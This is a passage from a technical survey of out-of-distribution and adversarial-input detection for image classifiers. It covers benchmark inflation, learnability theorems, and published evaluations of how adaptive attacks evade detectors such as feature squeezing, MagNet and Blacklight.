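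They traced most of the inflation to information about which class an image resembles. They gave one detector a list of an image's distances to every class, and another the same distances sorted by size, which removed the information about which distance belonged to which class. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the unsorted list and 3.1 with the sorted one. If most texture images lay near the class "velvet", for example, the first detector could learn to reject anything near velvet, which would be little help with images of unfamiliar animals.

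For detectors that use a weighted sum, Lee and Kang derive a formula:

inflation = length of Δ × (1 − cos θ)

Δ is the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of the tested OOD dataset, scaled by how widely the data vary. θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The formula gives inflation in *d′*, a measure of separation that, unlike AUROC, has no upper limit. If Δ has a length of 2 and θ is 60°, the inflation is 2 × (1 − cos 60°) = 1. The inflation is zero if all the OOD datasets lie in the same direction. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the formula's results had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation. Developers can apply the formula to the data they used for fitting, provided they have several OOD datasets.

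### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for OOD images among ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators reviewed each of these with the help of an AI model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 655 images as OOD, found an ImageNet object in 962, and left out 980 as ambiguous. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

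Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than earlier benchmarks. The best of eight ImageNet classifiers, each tested with 21 detectors, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ had a rate of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 5.8% on OpenImage-O.

Models like CLIP, which compare images with text, did better when they also had names of possible OOD classes. The lowest FPR@95 was 51.3% with names that a language model suggested as closely related to the ImageNet classes, and 6.0% with the correct names. No user would have the correct names in advance, but the 6.0% result shows that the models' image vectors contain enough information to separate most of these images.

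The difficulty could come from the shared source, which leaves no difference in style for a detector to use, or from how the images were selected. Human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of an ImageNet class, so the set consists largely of things that people confuse with those classes. The selection seems more important, because EVA02-L's lowest FPR@95 was 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, which also shares ImageNet's collection process but has classes that people can easily tell apart from ImageNet's.

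### From a score to a detection rate

Because FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k is measured on only 655 images, it has a margin of error of up to about 3.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. This margin accounts for variation among images of the same kind, but not for the much larger differences in FPR@95 between kinds of image.

The share of OOD inputs that a deployed detector wrongly accepts depends on which kinds occur and how often. Suppose 90% of them resemble OpenImage-O and 10% resemble Fi-ImageNet-1k. EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ would then accept 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 65.0%, or about 12%, of the OOD inputs. If the proportions were reversed, it would accept about 59%. Developers rarely know the proportions, and some inputs will resemble neither dataset. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein doubt that there is always a meaningful "true" distribution of OOD inputs.

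The 5.8% miss rate on OpenImage-O is good evidence that Mahalanobis++ detects those images better than the 20 other detectors do with the same classifier, but it is not evidence that the detector will catch 94% of the unfamiliar inputs a user encounters.

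## Can a detector know what it was never shown?

Most detectors described so far learn only from ID data, yet users expect them to recognise inputs from distributions that nobody has sampled. Some researchers have studied how much information a trained classifier retains about unfamiliar inputs. Others have tried to prove what an ideal detector could learn from a finite set of ID samples.

### Unusual features and uncertain labels

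Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier don't measure what they should, which is how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual the input's features are, while logit scores, such as MSP, measure how uncertain the classifier is about the input's label.

To show the difference, Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. A network can separate cats from vehicles using features such as fur, which dogs also have. When the network was given dogs as OOD inputs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. In another test, a classifier of automobiles and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it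 labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them.

A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk, so more than one label could be right. When Li and colleagues used logit scores to distinguish such photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 60%. Conversely, ImageNet classifiers were about as confident on close-ups of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet images.

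MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three OOD datasets, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy also averaged more than 60%. But the classifier made a large difference. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP wrongly accepted 83% of the images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with the largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on images from across the internet.

The rates were even higher on text. BART, a language model, had been trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the threshold on logit scores was set to accept 95% of ID examples, it also accepted 95% to 96% of examples based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. But the caption examples use the same three labels, so BART may have classified many of them correctly. In that case, accepting them would do little harm to a user who only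 wants to avoid errors.

High failure rates don't by themselves prove that the scores measure the wrong thing, and a score that does can still be useful if what it measures usually correlates with whether an input is out-of-distribution. The far-OOD results on standard benchmarks suggest that it often does. Li and colleagues' argument is most useful for predicting that detection will fail on new classes that share the features the network uses to tell its own classes apart.

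### Missing information and unused information

A feature detector can fail because ID and OOD inputs have the same features, or because it gives too much weight to features that don't separate them. To measure the two problems, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on further images of both kinds. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from. They attribute the oracle's errors to indistinguishable features.

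They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the main directions in which the ID and OOD features vary, and kept the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC. If the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 75%, the restricted one 87% and the oracle 90%, then irrelevant features account for 12 points of the 25-point shortfall from 100%, indistinguishable features for 10, and other causes for 3.

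On four ImageNet classifiers, restricting the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But choosing the directions required the OOD images. The best directions for ImageNet-OOD made a small transformer much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist plants, so a developer who has only ID data cannot choose one set of directions that works for every kind of OOD input.

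Li and colleagues call the error from indistinguishable features irreducible, which is too strong. Their oracle is linear, and a more flexible classifier might separate some of the same features. Earlier layers may also contain information that the final features have lost.

Balachandran found a similar gap on text, using newsgroup posts about Mac hardware as the unseen class. Detectors fitted only to ID data had AUROCs of 51% to 60%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both ID and Mac hardware posts reached 88%. The network's responses contained much of the information needed to separate the two, but the detectors could not learn which part of it to use from ID data alone.

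### Do the proposed remedies help?

An obvious remedy is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "unknown" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An extra class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

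Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers, has the same weakness. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that the method uses a large and varied collection because developers can rarely find training data that fully represent future OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

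It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 points under covariate shift, measured on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from other collections. A network trained to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of images may also give them on unusual pictures of the classes it was trained to recognize. Accuracy on ordinary ID images fell as well, whereas Liu and colleagues had found almost no change in their outlier experiments. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

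Bayesian methods and ensembles use several versions of a network and compare their predictions. Their total uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the disagreement is about 0.37 nats. If both networks give 90% and 10%, the disagreement is zero. This disagreement is the mutual information mentioned earlier, also called epistemic uncertainty.

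Li and colleagues object that more ID data reduce the disagreement without making OOD inputs less common. They tested this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks whose final layer had a probability distribution over its weights. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a network with fixed weights. This is a serious problem for methods of that type, but the test varied only the weights of a linear final layer, which a large dataset determines almost completely. Whole networks trained separately may still disagree where there are no data.

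Larger models and more varied training data help, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest DINOv2 model had more than 5% error from indistinguishable features, and the best of six detection scores stayed below the oracle at every model size. In a wider comparison of 54 models, some of the biggest improvements came from training on ImageNet-21K, which contains the classes that were supposed to be new.

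It is less clear whether a different training method would preserve more of the useful information. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four training losses on OpenOOD and found that the ordinary one, cross-entropy, gave the most consistent AUROCs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes conflicting findings. Some researchers constrain training because classifiers can otherwise lose the information that sets OOD inputs apart. Others have found that a linear classifier detects OOD inputs better from layers where each class's features have collapsed more tightly together.

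### What it would mean for detection to be learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider what any algorithm could achieve. They call an ID distribution paired with an OOD distribution a domain. The algorithm receives *n* samples from the ID distribution and none from the OOD distribution, and must produce a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Leaving aside the labels of the accepted inputs, detection is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm satisfies the following for every domain in the set:

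expected error after *n* samples − lowest possible error ≤ ε(*n*)

Here ε(*n*) must shrink to zero as *n* grows. The lowest possible error is that of the best rule available to the algorithm, for example the best rule that a network of a certain size can represent. The algorithm doesn't know which domain it faces, so it has to work for all of them.

If the ID and OOD distributions can overlap, a detector cannot in general learn from ID samples alone which inputs to reject. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. Inputs between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting this region causes errors on 5% of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on 45%. If 90% are OOD, the two error rates swap. The right choice depends on how common OOD inputs are, and ID samples contain no information about that.

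Fang and colleagues also prove impossibility results for domains without any overlap. These results use the VC dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can accept or reject in every possible combination. Rules of the form "accept everything below *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule can accept the larger of two numbers and reject the smaller. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but under mild conditions it makes OOD detection impossible to learn.

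"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) shows that, for fully connected ReLU networks, detection is learnable over all domains where in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images. A large enough network can then learn detection in principle, but the definition of learnability puts no practical limit on the number of samples it needs.

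### A gap that the samples cannot reveal

An example on a line shows why separate distributions aren't enough. Suppose a detector has seen 1,000 ID samples, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that none of them fell in a particular interval of length 0.00001 is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The samples therefore fit two domains. In one, ID inputs can occur anywhere between 0 and 1. In the other, they never occur in the short interval, and every OOD input lies at a single point inside it.

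If the detector accepts that point, it will accept every OOD input in the second domain. Rejecting it adds almost no error in the first domain. But the same reasoning applies to nearly every point between 0 and 1, and a detector that rejected them all would reject nearly every ID input. Collecting more samples doesn't solve the problem, because the interval could be even shorter.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a construction of this kind to prove that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some non-overlapping domain, where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. If α is 10%, the bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything. The result holds even if the algorithm knows α. It also disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' paper,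 that detection is learnable if a sufficiently simple family of rules contains a good rule for every domain. In the counterexample, each rule rejects only one point between 0 and 1.

### How a minimum distance helps

Garov and Chaudhuri then show that modest extra assumptions make detection learnable. If every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from every possible ID input, and the developer knows τ, the detector can accept all inputs within τ of a training sample and reject the rest, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects an ID input only when no training sample lies within τ of it.

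If ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.01, the developer can divide the line into 100 cells of that width. One sample in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. The developer can ignore cells that each contain less than 0.05% of the ID probability, because together they contain less than 5%. For each remaining cell, the chance that *N* samples all miss it is at most 0.9995^*N*. With about 15,200 samples, the chance of missing at least one of these cells is at most 5%, so the error stays below 5% with at least 95% probability for any ID distribution in that range.

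This is uniform learnability, which means the developer can state in advance a number of samples that is enough for every domain in the set. That number can be enormous. In ten dimensions, a cube with sides of length 1 contains about 10²⁵ cells small enough for the same argument, and images and their features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real data may occupy very few of the cells, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this.

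### The no-free-lunch theorem

If ID inputs can lie anywhere on an infinite line, no fixed number of samples is enough to learn OOD detection, even if ID and OOD inputs are always some minimum distance apart. Garov and Chaudhuri derive this from a no-free-lunch theorem for OOD detection. The theorem applies if there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which every split into ID and OOD occurs in some possible domain, and if probability can be distributed freely among the points on each side of the split.

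Suppose an algorithm always uses 100 samples. Take 300 points spaced 2τ apart, and choose 200 at random as the ID inputs and the other 100 as the OOD inputs, with the points within each group equally likely. The algorithm sees at most 100 of the ID points, so it cannot tell the remaining ID points, of which there are at least 100, from the 100 OOD points. If the detector accepts all these unseen points, it accepts every OOD input, and if it rejects them all, it rejects at least half of the ID inputs. Its average error over the possible choices is therefore at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2. With α = 10%, no algorithm can guarantee a lower error than a detector that accepts everything.

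An algorithm that used 1,000 samples would fail in the same way on 3,000 points. The finite number of digital images helps little, because there are 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images and the construction works against any training set up to a third of that number.

The algorithm can avoid this problem if it can set the number of samples after looking at some of the data. It can first draw about 150 samples and measure the distance from the first sample to the one furthest from it. With a probability of at least 97.5%, the region within that distance of the first sample contains at least 97.5% of the ID probability. The algorithm can then calculate how many more samples a region of that size requires. In the 300-point example, the points are widely spread, so it would need many more.

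Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability. The algorithm always stops and reaches the required accuracy with the required probability, but nobody can say beforehand how many samples it will need. Several problems that are impossible under the uniform definition are solvable under this one.

The minimum distance can also be replaced by a limit on how abruptly a density *f* changes:

|*f*(x) − *f*(y)| ≤ *C* × |x − y|^γ

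With *C* = 5 and γ = 1, for example, the density can change by at most 0.05 over a distance of 0.01. If the OOD density satisfies this limit and the distributions don't overlap, the OOD density is zero at every ID point and at most 0.05 within 0.01 of one. Few OOD inputs then come close to ID inputs, so a detector that accepts small areas around its samples makes few mistakes. If the ID density satisfies the limit instead, it must be low near OOD inputs, and the detector should accept only areas where it finds many samples. Either version excludes the example with the short interval, where the ID distribution has a hole with sharp edges and the OOD inputs are concentrated at a single point.

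### Are real inputs kinder than the worst case?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties like these, and because nobody selects the test data to defeat the detector. This is a reasonable defence, since learnability requires success on every domain in a set, however contrived, and photographs of textures aren't chosen to fill the gaps between ImageNet pictures. Fang and colleagues likewise equate far-OOD detection with the case where there is a minimum distance, and leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible.

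But the distance has to exist in the space where the detector measures it. No photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a cat, yet the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats almost the same features. Developers also can't check τ, *C* or γ for OOD inputs they have never seen. A batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use would supply some of the missing information, and some guarantees require such a batch.

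Current detectors can also fail on ordinary shifts. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness, from their atomic structure. In each test they left out one group of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and used it as the OOD data. This resembles real use, because people often use such networks to search for new kinds of material. Across 264 combinations of network, property and group, the best detector averaged an AUROC of 53.1%.

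A linear classifier given labelled examples of both groups averaged only 54.3%. In most cases, the features apparently contained no usable trace of the difference. In a minority of cases, the linear classifier separated the groups almost perfectly but the ordinary detectors did not. These networks predict numbers, so their training doesn't encourage the features to form separate clusters, as training an image classifier does. The results therefore don't contradict the better results on images, but they suggest that those may not carry over to other fields.

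Some of the failures did little harm because, in 111 of the 264 cases, the network was at least as accurate on the OOD materials as on familiar ones, and a user would have had little reason to reject them. In the other 153 cases the network was less accurate on the OOD materials, and detectors based on distance or density tended to do better where the loss of accuracy was larger. Overall, though, the detectors were not much help in avoiding bad predictions. On a scale where rejecting inputs at random scores 0 and rejecting the worst predictions first scores 1, they averaged between 0.14 and 0.37.

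Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detection algorithms for different situations rather than expect one to work everywhere. Doing so requires some idea of which unfamiliar inputs are likely. Developers can reasonably hope that these inputs will be easier to detect than the worst case only if nobody is choosing them to fool the detector.

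## How are adversarial inputs detected, and why do detectors fail?

Detectors of adversarial inputs rely on the assumption that an alteration leaves traces that natural images lack. These traces might be in the pixels, in the network's features, or in how its predictions respond to further small changes. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) hypothesise that a machine can detect such alterations even if people cannot see them.

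In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) give a reason to expect attacks to leave traces. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers picture this part as a thin curved surface and call it the data manifold. Moving along the surface can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. An attack changes the network's label but not what the picture shows, so it probably pushes the image off the surface. Feinman and colleagues call this an assumption.

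Detecting an attack can be useful even when nobody needs the correct label. Miller and colleagues point out that if an attacker supplies the image and is the only person who sees the answer, a correct label helps nobody, but an alarm lets the operator block the attacker.

### A second network trained on attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. After training the classifier as usual, they made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then froze the classifier and trained the detector to tell originals from copies using the classifier's activations. On equal numbers of original and adversarial test images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy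 below 30%.

A detector of this kind learns the traces of the attacks in its training set. When Metzen and colleagues trained one on large alterations, it did poorly on small ones. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a similar detector, trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method, that missed an attack that changes only a few pixels.

Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. When they altered images to fool both the classifier and the detector, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, and the classifier still labeled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. Training the detector on such attacks kept its accuracy above 70%.

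### Statistics of the features

Feinman and colleagues measured how close an input's features *f* lie to those of training images with the same predicted label:

density = average of exp(−(distance from *f* to training image *i*)² / σ²) over all training images *i* of the predicted class

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density falls with distance. With σ = 1 and three training images at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1, the density is 0.50. At distances of 2, 2 and 3, it is 0.01, low enough that the detector would flag the input.

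An altered input can also end up very near the wrong class, where density is high. A second measurement, added for these cases, is how much the network's predictions vary over 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called dropout. A simple classifier that combined the two measurements detected altered images with AUROCs of 85% to 93%.

Local intrinsic dimensionality, which Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed as a detector in 2018, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. On a line, doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and on a flat surface it quadruples them. If 10 training images lie within some distance of an input and 80 lie within twice that distance, the local dimension is log 8 / log 2 = 3. If 320 lie within twice that distance, it is 5. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial inputs tend to have higher values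 than normal ones, and reported that their method detected five attacks better than earlier scores did.

Lee and colleagues designed their 2018 Mahalanobis detector to detect attacks as well as OOD inputs. It uses distances from several layers because an adversarial change may be easier to see in the middle of the network than at the end. They reported that it detected attacks better than local dimensionality did.

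### Simplifying or rebuilding the image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the idea that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. Their detector classifies an image, simplifies ("squeezes") it, classifies it again and compares the two predictions. It can squeeze the image by reducing the number of brightness levels or by smoothing out differences between neighbouring pixels. With 8 brightness levels instead of 256, for example, values of 130 and 138 both become 146, which erases an attacker's change from one to the other.

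If the softmax values for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1 before squeezing and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the absolute differences add up to 1.4. The values for an ordinary image should change much less. Using several squeezers together, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. They tested eleven kinds of attack, none designed to evade the detector, and wrote that they could not guarantee success against an attacker who adapts.

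MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained only on natural images, so it should rebuild them well and altered ones badly. MagNet rejects an image that differs too much from its reconstruction. Otherwise, it passes the reconstruction to the classifier, since rebuilding is meant to remove small alterations. Meng and Chen's main claim was that this works without changes to the classifier or knowledge of the attack.

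These detectors were inconsistent even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested local dimensionality, feature squeezing and rebuilding methods such as MagNet on eleven kinds of attack. Each did very well on some kinds, but none did well on all of them. The paper's own detector learns which activations are normal at each layer and how activations in one layer normally lead to those in the next. It detected over 90% of attacks of every kind, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of ordinary images in most tests and fewer than 15% on ImageNet.

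### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier but is unaware of the detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about both.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

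Some of their results follow. Alteration size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the increases are relative to attacks on an unprotected classifier.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images, MNIST | Caught 98.5% | All attacks succeeded, with alterations 10% larger |
| Metzen and colleagues' second network, CIFAR-10 | Caught 81%, with 28% false alarms | Detector failed completely, with alterations 34% larger |
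| Kernel density, MNIST | Worked | Detector failed, with alterations 86% larger |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | Caught 95% | 98% of attacks succeeded, with alterations about five times as large |
| Blurring the image, MNIST | Undid 80% of attacks | Attacks succeeded, with alterations no larger |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker. This was mainly because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. None of the ten withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

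Keeping the trained detector secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of a protected classifier on separate data and attacked the copy, as an attacker with limited knowledge would. With the extra-class detector, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original, the same share as with an unprotected classifier.

Several supposed signs of adversarial inputs turned out to be artifacts of a particular dataset or attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial MNIST digits differ from natural ones in directions along which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this and traced it to the pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always black in MNIST and which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

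Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of altered images had a higher density than their originals, the reverse of what we would expect if altered images lay off the surface that natural images occupy. A statistical test that compares whole sets of images could not distinguish 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 images from natural ones.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic properties set altered images apart, but they did not prove that none exist. Of the ten detectors, they considered only dropout not completely broken, and evading it required much larger alterations. Their first attempt to evade it failed and made it look far more secure than it was, since the detector still caught 60% of the images. A second attempt with a better-chosen objective succeeded 98% of the time.

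### Why a fixed attack is a poor test

An attack that ignores the detector looks for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, and stops when it finds a good one. If the detector catches that image, this shows little about whether it would catch the others the attacker could have used. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8 in either direction, each has up to 17 possible values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images that look nearly the same. Even if only one in a billion of them fooled both the classifier and the detector, the attacker would have about 10³⁷⁷¹ to choose from.

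Most detectors are smooth mathematical functions, so an attacker who knows the detector can work out which small changes make an image look more normal to it, just as with the classifier. The attacker can then search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal, which is faster than guessing at random. Adding a detector reduces the number of images the attacker can use, but not necessarily to zero.

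OOD inputs usually arise without anyone searching for inputs that the detector misses. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 of the unfamiliar images from a certain source. As long as the source stays the same, the miss rate should stay about the same. But an attacker who can find the missed images can use them every time, and the miss rate approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues defeated MSP in this way, by adjusting noise images to raise the classifier's confidence.

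This difference also affects how long benchmark results stay valid. A published OOD detector works as well on texture images next year as it does now, but once an attack detector is published, attackers can design new attacks against it.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

After 2017, more researchers began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, several of them detectors, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They got past all thirteen, even though most of the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack.

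The earlier tests had usually failed because the attack did not suit the defence. Some researchers had changed a standard attack too little, and others had made it so complicated that it no longer searched well. Tramèr and colleagues found no strategy that worked against every defence, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. A developer therefore cannot certify a detector by running a standard set of attacks. Somebody has to study how the detector works and try to break it, and developers have little incentive to try as hard as an attacker would.

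### Detectors of 2026

Some recent papers present a detector along with direct attacks on its scores. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the original labels of images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the label the classifier chose. For example, if the classifier chooses "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" only 5%, the system will probably reject the image.

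They set the thresholds to reject about 5% of ordinary images and attacked each detector through its own score, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value. These shares of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the detector:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| MSP | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | 100% |
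| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The verifier is clearly the best of these, but it still missed more than half of the attacks. When the attacks limited the total size of the alteration instead of the change to each value, the verifier missed 96% of them on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they didn't train the verifier on attacks aimed at it, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1%. The "activation signatures" that guide the training made detection slightly worse, though they improved the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the protection therefore comes from training the verifier to classify attacked images correctly, which fits a theorem by Tramèr that links detecting attacks to classifying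 them correctly.

A detector that reads a network's activations stops working when the developer replaces the network. *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, keeps most of the old detector and learns to translate the new network's activations for it. Averaged over three datasets and four attacks that targeted both systems, this method had an AUROC of 87.7%, against 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better.

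That AUROC may be too high, because every attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. In Metzen and colleagues' test, the detector performed close to chance only at certain weightings of these two goals, so a test at a single weighting could have missed the weakness.

Another approach looks for attacks in batches of inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch with a reference set of clean images by measuring how widely the features spread and how they react when random noise is added to each image. To set the threshold, it repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the difference. The detector raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the differences from the random splits, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

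With a CIFAR-10 classifier and pixel changes limited to 4/255, the detector caught every batch of ten images altered by an ordinary attack. When Zhou and colleagues designed the attack to also reduce the detector's score, the detector caught 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. With the measure of spread alone, the detection rate for batches of ten fell from 100% to 19%, so most of the resistance came from combining the two measures.

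A larger batch helps detection only if enough of its images are altered. In batches of 50 images, the detector caught 90% of batches when 40% of the images were altered, but only 35% when 20% were. The altered images in these mixed batches came from the ordinary attack, and a patient attacker could both adapt the images to the detector and mix them with more unaltered ones. An alarm doesn't show which images were altered, or even that any were, because the test responds to any difference from the reference set, including a harmless change in the kind of photographs people send.

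### Watching a series of queries

Many attackers cannot see inside the network and have to learn about it by sending inputs and studying the outputs. If they see only the labels, they may need tens of thousands of very similar queries to produce one successful adversarial image. Stateful detectors record past queries to try to catch this search before it succeeds. Xu and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that detecting failed attempts would help an online service, because an attacker with unlimited tries may need to succeed only once.

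An early version from 2020 compared only queries from the same account, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid it. Blacklight (2022) compares queries across all accounts. It divides each image into short runs of pixels, converts each run into a compact code called a hash, and checks a sample of the hashes against a database of earlier ones. Many matches suggest that someone is sending slight variations of one image.

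Harmless queries can also be similar. Successive frames from a security camera, for example, share most of their background, so Blacklight often flags them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. For each group of similar queries, it tracks the probability the classifier gives to the first query's label. Successive probabilities are correlated in an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but they showed no such pattern in the paper's camera footage.

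They hid the first 50 queries of an attack among about 7,000 ordinary images, including camera frames. Averaged over five attacks, the rates were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | ImageNet, caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-step detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

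The two-step detector needed about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to detect an attack, while the attacks tested usually need more than 20,000 to succeed.

Lee, Fang and Chang also tested OARS, an adaptive attack that first probes a stateful detector to learn how different its queries must be to avoid a match. OARS never succeeded against their similarity check within 50,000 queries, but it succeeded on 35% to 55% of ImageNet images against Blacklight. The researchers also found a simpler way past Blacklight, which exploits the gap between real similarity and the hashes that approximate it. They added secret randomness to their own check to make this harder. The results are encouraging, but the test covered only 20 images per dataset, and the paper reports no attack designed against the second check.

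Stateful detection can also miss attackers who train a substitute network and use it to find altered images, because they may need very few queries to the real network. Forcing attackers to use substitutes still helps if a good substitute is hard to build.

### What a credible test includes

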